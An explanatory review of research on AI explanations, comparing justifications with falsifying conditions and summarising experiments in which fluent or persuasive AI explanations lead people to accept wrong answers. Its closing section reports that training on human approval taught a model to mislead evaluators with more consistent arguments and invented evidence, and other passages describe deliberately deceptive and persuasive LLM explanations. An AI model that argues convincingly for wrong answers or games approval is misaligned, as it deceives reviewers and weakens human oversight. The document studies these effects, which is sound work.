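# Explanations that say what would show an AI output wrong, compared with explanations that argue for it

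## What is the difference between arguing for an answer and saying what would show it wrong?

Many AI systems propose an answer and leave the final decision to a person, such as a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis or a property manager checking a reading of a contract. This person, the reviewer, usually cannot see how the system reached its answer, so designers attach an explanation. Explainable AI is the field that builds and tests these explanations. Some explanations give the reviewer reasons to believe the answer. Others name facts that would show it wrong, or describe what would have made the model answer differently.

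### One lease, three explanations

Suppose an AI system reads a lease and answers that the tenant may leave on 60 days' notice. It could give any of these explanations.

| Explanation | Wording in the lease case | Where a reviewer would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Clause 14 gives the tenant the right to leave on 60 days' notice. | Clause 14 |
| Falsifying condition | The answer is wrong if a later amendment removes clause 14, or if the tenant is in arrears. | The amendments and the rent account |
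| Counterfactual explanation | Had clause 14 named only the landlord, the model would have answered no. | The model, run again on an edited lease |

A justification gives reasons for believing the output. Suppose an AI cites clause 14 of a lease as giving a right to leave. A reviewer who checks the clause will find that right there. But clause 14 would read the same if a later amendment had deleted it, so checking it makes the reviewer more confident in either case, without showing whether the answer is correct.

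A falsifying condition is a statement about the world or the task that, if true, shows the output is wrong. In this example, the conditions tell the reviewer to check for rent arrears and an amendment, but give no reason to agree with the answer. If the rent account shows arrears, the answer is wrong, however plainly clause 14 supports it. If the reviewer finds neither arrears nor an amendment, that rules out two possible errors, but others may remain. For example, the right might begin only after the first year.

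A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the model to give another output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives a typical example, in which a rejected applicant learns that the system would have accepted them if their income were $200 higher. This helps an applicant who wants a different result next time, but it doesn't show whether the rejection was correct, because it describes the model, not the applicant's ability to pay.

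People easily confuse what would change a model's output with what would make the output false, and both with what a reviewer can check. If an amendment in a separate folder makes the lease answer false, a model that never received the folder will still give the same answer. Rewording clause 14 might change the model's answer to "no" without changing the clause's legal meaning or the tenant's right. The tenant's arrears may be a valid falsifying condition, but the reviewer cannot check it if they appear only in an account the reviewer has no permission to open. Verifiability is how far an explanation lets a reviewer establish whether the output is correct. If a model reads leases well, the changes that alter its output will mostly be the ones that make its original answer false, but a reviewer cannot rely on this when the worry is that the model has misread this lease.

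The comparison also includes three other formats. A counter-explanation appears beside the output and gives reasons why it may be wrong. For example, the system might add that clause 14 is vague about when the 60 days begin. Unlike a falsifying condition, a counter-explanation can be true even when the answer is correct. A two-sided explanation gives reasons for and against the output together. Evidence without a verdict shows the reviewer the clause, the amendments and the rent account, but no answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this last format called evaluative AI, in which the system supplies evidence for and against each possible answer but recommends none.

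### Counting right and wrong acceptances

To compare these formats, researchers need to know what reviewers do with them. Over-reliance means accepting outputs that are wrong, as when the manager accepts the 60-day answer although an amendment has removed clause 14. Under-reliance means rejecting outputs that are right. Discrimination is the gap between two rates:

discrimination = (share of right outputs accepted) − (share of wrong outputs accepted)

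A reviewer who accepts everything has a discrimination of zero, and so does one who rejects everything or tosses a coin.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) object that these definitions judge the reviewer by outcomes. They imagine two identical loan applications on which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the same decision to follow the AI counts as appropriate in one case and as over-reliance in the other. They also imagine a reviewer who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring to that AI seems sensible even when it errs. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the reviewer accepts the output of whichever party is expected to do better.

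The objection is a good argument against grading a single decision. It is weaker against comparing rates over many decisions, since bad luck of this kind should affect reviewers about equally whichever explanation they see. It hardly arises in the lease case, because whether the amendment exists is already settled when the manager decides.

Experimenters also have to choose when to show the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with behavioural data. In 20 of them, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. Without that first decision, experimenters cannot tell whether a participant who accepts a right answer got it from the AI or already held it. Some researchers therefore count only the cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed.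 They measure how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI's advice is wrong.

Results can look quite different when people decide on an answer before seeing the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, so people mostly erred by ignoring good advice. Acceptance rates from studies with a prior decision should not be compared with rates from studies without one.

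### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, while reliance is behaviour towards one output at a time. Asking reviewers how far they trust a system is easier than recording what they accept, but it measures only trust. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, the manager may distrust the lease reader and still accept its answer when short of time.

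In experiments, people's ratings have not always matched their behaviour. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants worked with a deliberately unhelpful assistant and received feedback. They rated its reliability at 2.5 on a 7-point scale, but then followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. A researcher who saw only the ratings would have concluded that the participants had learned to be careful.

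Ratings and performance can also rise together without showing whether people have become better at spotting the AI's errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), people who saw explanations reported more trust in the AI than people who saw only its recommendations (an average of 3.56 against 3.17), and they got more answers right (74% against 68%). These results are equally consistent with people spotting more errors and with people simply agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right.

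### Why accuracy is a poor substitute

Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, can also mislead. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 used it. A decision is correct when the reviewer accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Suppose that a reviewer accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones without an explanation, but 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones with a justification.

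| | No explanation | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 25 points |
| Accuracy if 80% of answers are right | 68% | 76% |
| Accuracy if 50% of answers are right | 65% | 62.5% |

The justification raises the reviewer's accuracy from 70% to 85% on right answers and lowers it from 60% to 40% on wrong ones. If 80% of the AI's answers are right, overall accuracy rises from 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60% = 68% to 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%. If half are right, it falls from 65% to 62.5%. Because the reviewer gains 15 points on right answers and loses 20 on wrong ones, the justification raises overall accuracy only when more than 20/35, or about 57%, of the answers are right.

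In the favourable setting, 20 of the 100 answers are wrong. The reviewer used to accept 8 of those and now accepts 12, so over-reliance has risen by half even though the overall score improved. A reviewer who accepted all 100 answers unread would score 80%, which is better than the 76% achieved with the justification.

Schoeffer and colleagues give a formula for the expected accuracy of a reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. If the AI is right with probability *a* and the reviewer accepts a share *A* of its outputs, expected accuracy is (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *A*. This rises with *A* whenever the AI is right more than half the time. With an AI that is 70% accurate, a reviewer who accepts 70% of outputs at random reaches 58%, and one who accepts them all reaches 70%. So an explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often will still improve their accuracy.

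The acceptance rate alone is no better. In another of their examples, seven of ten outputs are right and the reviewer accepts seven. Between 40% and 100% of the reviewer's decisions are correct, depending on which seven the reviewer accepts.

One refinement complicates the invented case. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a statistical model from the psychology of perception, to separate the ability to tell right advice from wrong from a general readiness to accept. They call the share of right outputs accepted the hit rate and the share of wrong outputs accepted the false alarm rate. The standard measure of ability is then

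*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. For the invented reviewer *d′* is 0.78 without the justification and 0.78 with it. On this model the reviewer's ability has not changed, and the fall from 30 to 25 points comes entirely from a lower threshold for accepting. The raw gap and *d′* therefore disagree about whether the justification did harm to discrimination, but neither registers any benefit, which is what the rise to 76% would have led a reader to expect. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws a similar line between the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

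Real data can follow much the same pattern. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right on 75% of the listings. Written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points. They raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice was 62.3% with explanations and 60.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. A direct test found no reliable difference between the effects on right and wrong advice, so there was no clear sign that the discrimination gap grew, though it did not shrink as it does in the invented case. Even in the best of the four conditions, participants made only 66.9% of decisions correctly, well short of the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the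 advice.

### Three aims that one explanation can have

Part of the confusion comes from expecting one explanation to serve several purposes. An explanation may describe how the model reached its output, help the reviewer judge whether that output is correct, or persuade the reviewer to agree with it.

Researchers have separated some of these aims for years. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) distinguished descriptive explanations, which follow the model as closely as possible, from persuasive ones, which follow it less closely to suit the user's preferences and knowledge. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separated faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, or how convincing people find it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*,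 adds utility, or whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals, such as making more accurate decisions.

In the lease example, the more faithful explanation is not necessarily the more useful one. If the model answered "60 days" because most leases of this type have such a clause, and found clause 14 only afterwards, its justification is unfaithful, but the reference to clause 14 still saves the manager some reading. The counterfactual about the landlord may describe the model exactly and still leave the manager with nothing to look up. Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation helps the person verify the answer. They accept that it matters for other purposes, such as finding faults in a model. Faithfulness also matters when the reviewer takes the explanation as a true account of the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully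 Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggests that this combination may be the worst case.

Of the aims an explanation can have, winning agreement fits the reviewer's task least well. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing towards the model's prediction, whether or not the model was correct. An explanation that was only plausible in this sense would make reviewers more likely to accept both right and wrong outputs, as in the invented case. A faithful account of the model can have the same effect if it adds no information about the question being decided. Mishra and colleagues suggest this as one reason their participants became no better at spotting bad advice, since the explanations described how the system had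 reached its verdict but gave no additional evidence about the car.

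## Do explanations that argue for an answer lead people to accept wrong ones?

Explanations that argue for an answer often lead people to accept wrong ones, though the size of the effect varies considerably and one recent experiment suggests the opposite. Researchers test this by giving some people an AI's answer alone and others the same answer with a justification, then counting how many right and wrong answers each group accepts.

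The best-known early experiment of this kind is in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal, Wu and colleagues. According to Mishra and colleagues, it found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether or not the advice was correct. This was awkward for explainable AI researchers, some of whom had expected explanations to help people spot wrong answers.

The pilot study *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) suggests why a wrong answer may not look wrong. In it, 121 people decided on loan applications with help from a system that was right on 8 of 12. One group saw only the system's recommendations, and another also saw the financial return it predicted for each option. People who saw these forecasts tended to follow the recommendations more often, especially the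 wrong ones. The system chose its recommendation by comparing the same forecasts, so a bad forecast produced both the wrong recommendation and a figure that looked like extra evidence for it.

### Trivia questions with a fluent assistant

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test using text from a language model. Each of 308 US adults answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An assistant called Theta gave the right answer to four of the eight, and participants did not learn afterwards which four. Some answers came alone, and others with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, or both.

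The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. The wrong answers therefore came with arguments as fluent as those for the right ones.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
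| Discrimination | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | 5.2 points | 3.0 points |

An explanation on its own raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. Kim and colleagues report no reliable difference between the two increases and conclude that explanations increase reliance whether the answer is right or wrong.

Discrimination is negative in the first two columns because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions tended to sound more plausible than the right ones. The explanations made discrimination slightly less negative. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that justifications raise over-reliance, but not that they make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers was already at 78% without an explanation, which left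 less room for it to rise.

Participants' ratings suggest that they could hardly tell a good argument from a bad one. On a 7-point scale, they rated the justification quality of explanations without sources at 5.52 on average when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. The explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave only a wrong answer, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when it added an explanation.

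Unlike the explanations, sources both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may come from more careful people clicking more. Adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers back up to 76.9%.

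Some of the explanations for wrong answers also contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanations were contradictory, 83.3% when they were consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. Readers could immediately check the claim against the population figures, so the figures worked much like a falsifying condition, although nobody had labelled them as one.

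The evidence on contradictions is weaker. The researchers found them in ChatGPT's text rather than planting them, and only three questions had them. Those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the right answers came with a contradictory explanation, so it is unclear whether a contradiction would also have made people reject right answers.

### Photographs of moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a task where mistakes matter more. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Everyone saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right on 10 of them. One group saw the AI's prediction with a confidence score. Another also read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process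 images. Participants judged each photograph with and without the AI, so the researchers could measure how much the AI changed their judgments.

When the AI was right, the prediction alone raised people's accuracy by 8.6 points, and the prediction with an explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 with the explanation. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, over-reliance on wrong predictions rose by the same amount that accuracy fell. The extra loss with explanations was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (*p* = 0.035).

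The explanations rarely contained made-up clinical signs. More often, they applied real diagnostic criteria to features that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation noted that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and a reader could see in the photograph that the mole was lopsided. But some harmless moles are lopsided too, so confirming the asymmetry did not show that the diagnosis was correct.

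Of two other groups, one saw a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the prediction, and the other saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis. When the prediction was right, people followed the written explanations more than either of these, and the difference was more noticeable where dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. This suggests that people responded partly to the presence of a plausible paragraph, not only to its content.

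### Screening proposals for a health competition

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to office work, conducted with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 real entries on global health equity should go through to the next round. They worked either without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

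Some of the screening criteria were factual and others were subjective. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they had read a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference for factual criteria. Screeners can look up whether an entry meets a factual requirement, but they can't check an opinion about its quality in the same way.

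Rationales increased agreement but did not improve selections beyond what recommendations alone achieved, according to both versions of the study. In the 2025 conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reported that recommendations improved on unaided screening, with or without rationales. The newer version, as described by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that recommendations improved decisions only when given without rationales. The stronger claim that rationales cancelled the benefit of the recommendations therefore rests on the later analysis.

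The harm came mainly from rejections. Screeners who read a rationale became especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, and they turned down more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. A decision counted as wrong if it differed from the panel's. That is a weaker standard than a biopsy or a population count, because early-stage ideas have no known correct answer and the panel may have misjudged some of them.

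The earlier paper also tracked mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more on the recommendation overrode it more often, particularly if it came with a rationale. The rationales may have helped the people who examined them, or screeners who already disagreed may have been looking for reasons to disagree.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

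If a study only counts acceptances, a reviewer who accepts a right answer for a bad reason is recorded as a success, even though they may apply the same bad reason to the next case.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this with 160 people who classified buildings by architectural style. Participants got no help, AI advice alone, advice with a correct explanation, or advice with an incorrect explanation. The incorrect explanations came with correct advice, so the AI might name the right style but point to the wrong features.

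People performed worse with the incorrect explanations, both while working with the AI and afterwards, when they classified buildings on their own. Their accounts of how to tell the styles apart also contained flawed reasoning. In the lease case, the manager might correctly accept the 60-day answer but also accept a false statement that such clauses always override later amendments, and then misread the next lease.

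This matters especially for language models because their justifications can be unfaithful. A reviewer who checks only whether the AI's answers are correct would not notice a wrong reason.

### Experiments in which explanations did better

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of justifications. The researchers gave 80 students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which requires close reasoning about short written arguments. The AI answered six correctly. Each student saw the AI's answer alone or with one of three additions: an explanation by ChatGPT-5, an explanation by a human expert, or the model's probability for each option.

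| | Answer alone | ChatGPT-5 explanation | Expert explanation | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. A general increase in willingness to agree cannot explain both changes. These students scored 72.5%, and were the only group to beat the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

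This result calls for some caution. Each group had 20 students, so the improvement on wrong answers is 38 corrections out of 80 instead of 22, all on the same four questions. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for corrections and for overall accuracy. One of the two may be an error, so the gain in accuracy is better supported than the gain in corrections. Corrections include only cases where a student rejected the AI's answer and chose the right one, not cases where a student switched to another wrong option, so the table does not give the acceptance rate for wrong answers. Even in the best group, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

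The same researchers found no such benefit on RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, which was either text or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61 on a 5-point scale) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, students were right about 34% of the time both before and after the explanation.

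In a second RAVEN experiment with 100 students, those who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, and accepted 84.2% of right ones. The differences between groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.055 for corrections).

Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment falls between these results. As the previous section described, explanations raised acceptance of right advice and had no clear effect on acceptance of wrong advice. Those figures pool two versions of the display, one of which also showed separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. In the version with only the overall verdict, people accepted 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice without an explanation, and about 72% and 60% with one. Both rates rose by about 4 points, so discrimination, the gap between them, stayed at about 12 points.

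Mishra and colleagues found no clear effect on wrong advice, but this is weak reassurance because each participant saw only four wrong verdicts. They estimate that explanations multiplied the odds of overriding wrong advice by 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20), so the data are compatible with either a noticeable decrease in those odds or a modest increase.

### Why the results differ

Three of the experiments report enough data to show how much the justification increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. For the LSAT experiment, only the increase for right answers is available.

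| Experiment | AI accuracy | Added to acceptance of right answers | Added to acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, trivia | 50% | 11.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues, moles, lay people | 83.3% | 4.8 points | 6.5 points |
| Mishra and colleagues, used cars | 75% | about 4 points | about 4 points |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | 60% | 26.7 points | Not reported (corrections rose by 20 points) |

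The task probably accounts for much of the difference. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and a student can check the steps of an explanation against the passage. The trivia questions depended on facts that people could not check without sources. In the mole photographs, people could see the features but did not know how much weight to give them. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems and are hard to map onto a grid of shapes. They also note that their experiments differed in the model, the quality of the explanations and other respects, so they cannot isolate the cause.

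The effort of checking an explanation also matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's summary and explanation took as much work as doing the reading oneself, and people accepted the AI's answer. But having the material to check an answer does not guarantee a benefit. The car buyers had the photographs, the specifications and a price, and they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

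The reviewer's own ability seems to matter, but the evidence is mixed. From a second experiment with 153 primary care doctors, Xu and colleagues concluded that the doctors, unlike the lay people, resisted the AI's mistakes. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the doctors' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with an explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did make the doctors' confidence better match whether they were right.

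However, the doctors had a much harder task than the lay people, because they had to name the condition themselves. Without the AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose when the AI was wrong. This could make them look more resistant than they were. In the competition experiment, Lane and colleagues found that rationales affected experts and non-experts in much the same way. Expertise may protect people more when it lets them check a reason against something definite than when the reason is itself a judgement.

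Whether explanations help overall also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the mole experiment, written explanations improved accuracy the most of the four formats, by 7.7 points against 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right on 10 of the 12 photographs. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, accuracy would have fallen by about 3.9 points with explanations and 3.0 with the prediction alone. By the same calculation as for the invented reviewer in the previous section, explanations beat the prediction alone only when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. For the trivia questions the threshold is about 29%, since explanations there increased acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. These thresholds are rough, and people might become warier of an AI that they saw failing often.

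Studies also differ in what they compare the justification with. Almost any AI help looks good compared with no AI at all. In the second RAVEN experiment, unaided students scored 24.6% and every group with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, but the groups with help did not differ significantly. If the experiment had left out the group that saw only the answer, the explanations would have seemed to cause an improvement that came from the answer.

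Leaving out the explanation also affects how people respond to an answer. In the trivia experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because it gave no explanation, and one found the one-sentence answers "incomplete". People who are used to chatbots that explain themselves may treat a bare answer as a sign that something is wrong. Part of the measured effect of a justification could then come from removing that suspicion, which any relevant paragraph of similar length might do. None of these experiments compared a justification with an equally long statement of what would show the answer wrong, which would separate this effect from the effect of arguing for the answer.

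## What happens when an explanation is made more persuasive?

Making an explanation more persuasive does not always make people agree with it more. When it does, they can accept more wrong answers along with the right ones. Researchers have studied this by keeping an AI's answer the same and varying how the explanation argues for it, how long the explanation is, or who delivers it.

### Three ways to argue for the same prediction

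Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked half of 320 people to judge whether a US resident earned more than $108,000 a year, and the other half to judge whether a secondary school student would pass a class. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, predicted the outcome of each case and was right roughly 70% of the time. Participants saw its prediction alone or with one of three explanations, which differed in the style the researchers had asked for. After each of their 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

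| What participants saw | Instruction to GPT-4o | Reliance compared with prediction alone | Participants who beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | None | – | 30.0% |
| Neutral explanation | Give an explanation | Higher (*p* = 0.03) | 31.2% |
| Mildly persuasive explanation | Use a persuasive style | Marginally higher (*p* < 0.09) | 22.5% |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | Use "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" | No reliable difference | 23.8% |

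The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Instead, reliance rose most clearly with the neutral explanation and tapered off with the extreme one. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the four groups (*p* = 0.44), and the differences in how many people outperformed the AI could also be due to chance.

The extreme texts may have failed because their absurd tone made some participants distrust them. One described a woman as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that these texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of persuasiveness.

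The neutral explanations also argued for the model's predictions to some extent, although the model had only been asked to explain them. For example, the same woman worked only 28 hours a week, which counts against a high income. The neutral explanation mentioned this but added that executives often receive bonuses and stock options.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers looked separately at right and wrong predictions. When people saw only the prediction, they followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. With explanations, agreement with wrong predictions rose as much as agreement with right ones, and in some groups more. This suggests that people became worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but the analysis was not planned in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated. The accuracy result doesn't resolve the question either. If the AI is right 70% of the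 time, and people agree five percentage points more often with right and wrong predictions alike, accuracy rises by only two points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

### False explanations and longer ones

The model in Marusich and colleagues' study generated arguments for whatever it had predicted. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, instead had a model generate arguments for claims the researchers knew were false. In their main analysis, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a "true" or "false" label. Others also saw an explanation that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, had written by completing the phrase "This is true because"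 or "This is false because".

A wrong label on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.72. Everyone in this comparison received the same wrong labels, so the extra change came from the explanations.

Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or emotional. Another possibility is that many people already leaned towards the truth, so honest explanations that agreed with them could change their ratings less. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and it is weaker evidence than the comparison with bare labels.

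Participants found explanations less credible when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons given. But those who scored well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations.

Extra length can also be persuasive. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Length probably does not explain the results of Marusich and colleagues, whose three versions had similar average word counts.

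### Why giving a reason can raise belief

Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people at a photocopier were more likely to let someone go ahead of them if that person gave a reason, even one as trivial as having to make copies. The trivial reason helped with a small request but made no difference for a larger one.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which explaining why a hypothesis might be true made people more confident that it was. Koehler proposed that people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true in order to explain it, and that this affects how they interpret the evidence afterwards. For example, someone who has just worked out why a tenant might be free to leave may then read an ambiguous lease clause as permission. However, people in these experiments usually produce the explanation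 themselves. A reviewer who reads an AI's explanation does less of the explaining, so the effect may be smaller.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* compared AI advice with and without reasons in an experiment with 420 participants, who first answered questions on physics, logic and probability. The AI always gave the wrong answer to the last question they discussed, which they had answered correctly and with 95% confidence on average. Of the participants who saw only a line stating the AI's answer, 17% switched to it, compared with 42% of those who exchanged messages with GPT-4.5, which argued for it. GPT-4.5 could also flatter people and respond to their objections, so reasons may account for only part of the difference.

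These results support a limited version of the older findings. Reasons can make a wrong answer more convincing, but people still respond to how good the reasons are, since they found illogical explanations less credible.

### Human and AI persuaders

In the last of the same paper's four experiments, some participants discussed the questions with another participant and others with GPT-5. The researchers assigned each persuader an answer to argue for. Participants ended up with the assigned answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% with a human. On the final question, the persuader always disagreed with the participant and was equally likely to be arguing for the right or the wrong answer.

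| | Human persuader | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded of a right answer | 65% | 78% |
| Persuaded of a wrong answer | 33% | 63% |
| Discrimination | 32 points | 15 points |

GPT-5 was 13 points more successful than people at persuading participants when it argued for the right answer, and 30 points more successful when it argued for the wrong one. The difference between these two advantages could be due to chance (*p* = 0.27 for the interaction). If it is real, participants judged human arguments well partly because people defended wrong answers badly. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as people's, and nearly all the participants who talked to it guessed that it was an AI.

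Marusich and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every decision, so their results may understate the effect of persuasive explanations on reviewers who rarely learn whether they were right. In the 420-person experiment, participants learned to discount a persuasive but unreliable assistant only when they found out the correct answers. With this feedback, 67% followed the final wrong advice of an assistant that had been right four times, compared with 21% for one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

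### Training a model on human approval

Developers may never ask a model to be persuasive and still train it to be. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to score well with it. If the people judging cannot always tell right answers from wrong ones, the model can gain approval without becoming more accurate. The share of answers that people approve is

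approval = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

where *p* is the share of answers that are right, *h* is the share of right answers people accept, and *f* is the share of wrong answers they accept. Suppose half the answers are right, and people accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. They approve 60% of answers overall. To raise approval to 70%, the model could give right answers 75% of the time instead of 50%. It could also make its wrong answers convincing enough for people to accept 60% of them. Training that rewards only approval favours whichever change is easier.

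In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a model that answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. People had three minutes to check each answer against the story. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%, though its accuracy barely changed. Training with a second version of the reward model gave a similar result. Acceptance of wrong computer programs also rose, from 29.6% to 47.9%.

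Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. Contradictions seemed to help people reject wrong answers in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, and training on approval may remove that kind of clue.

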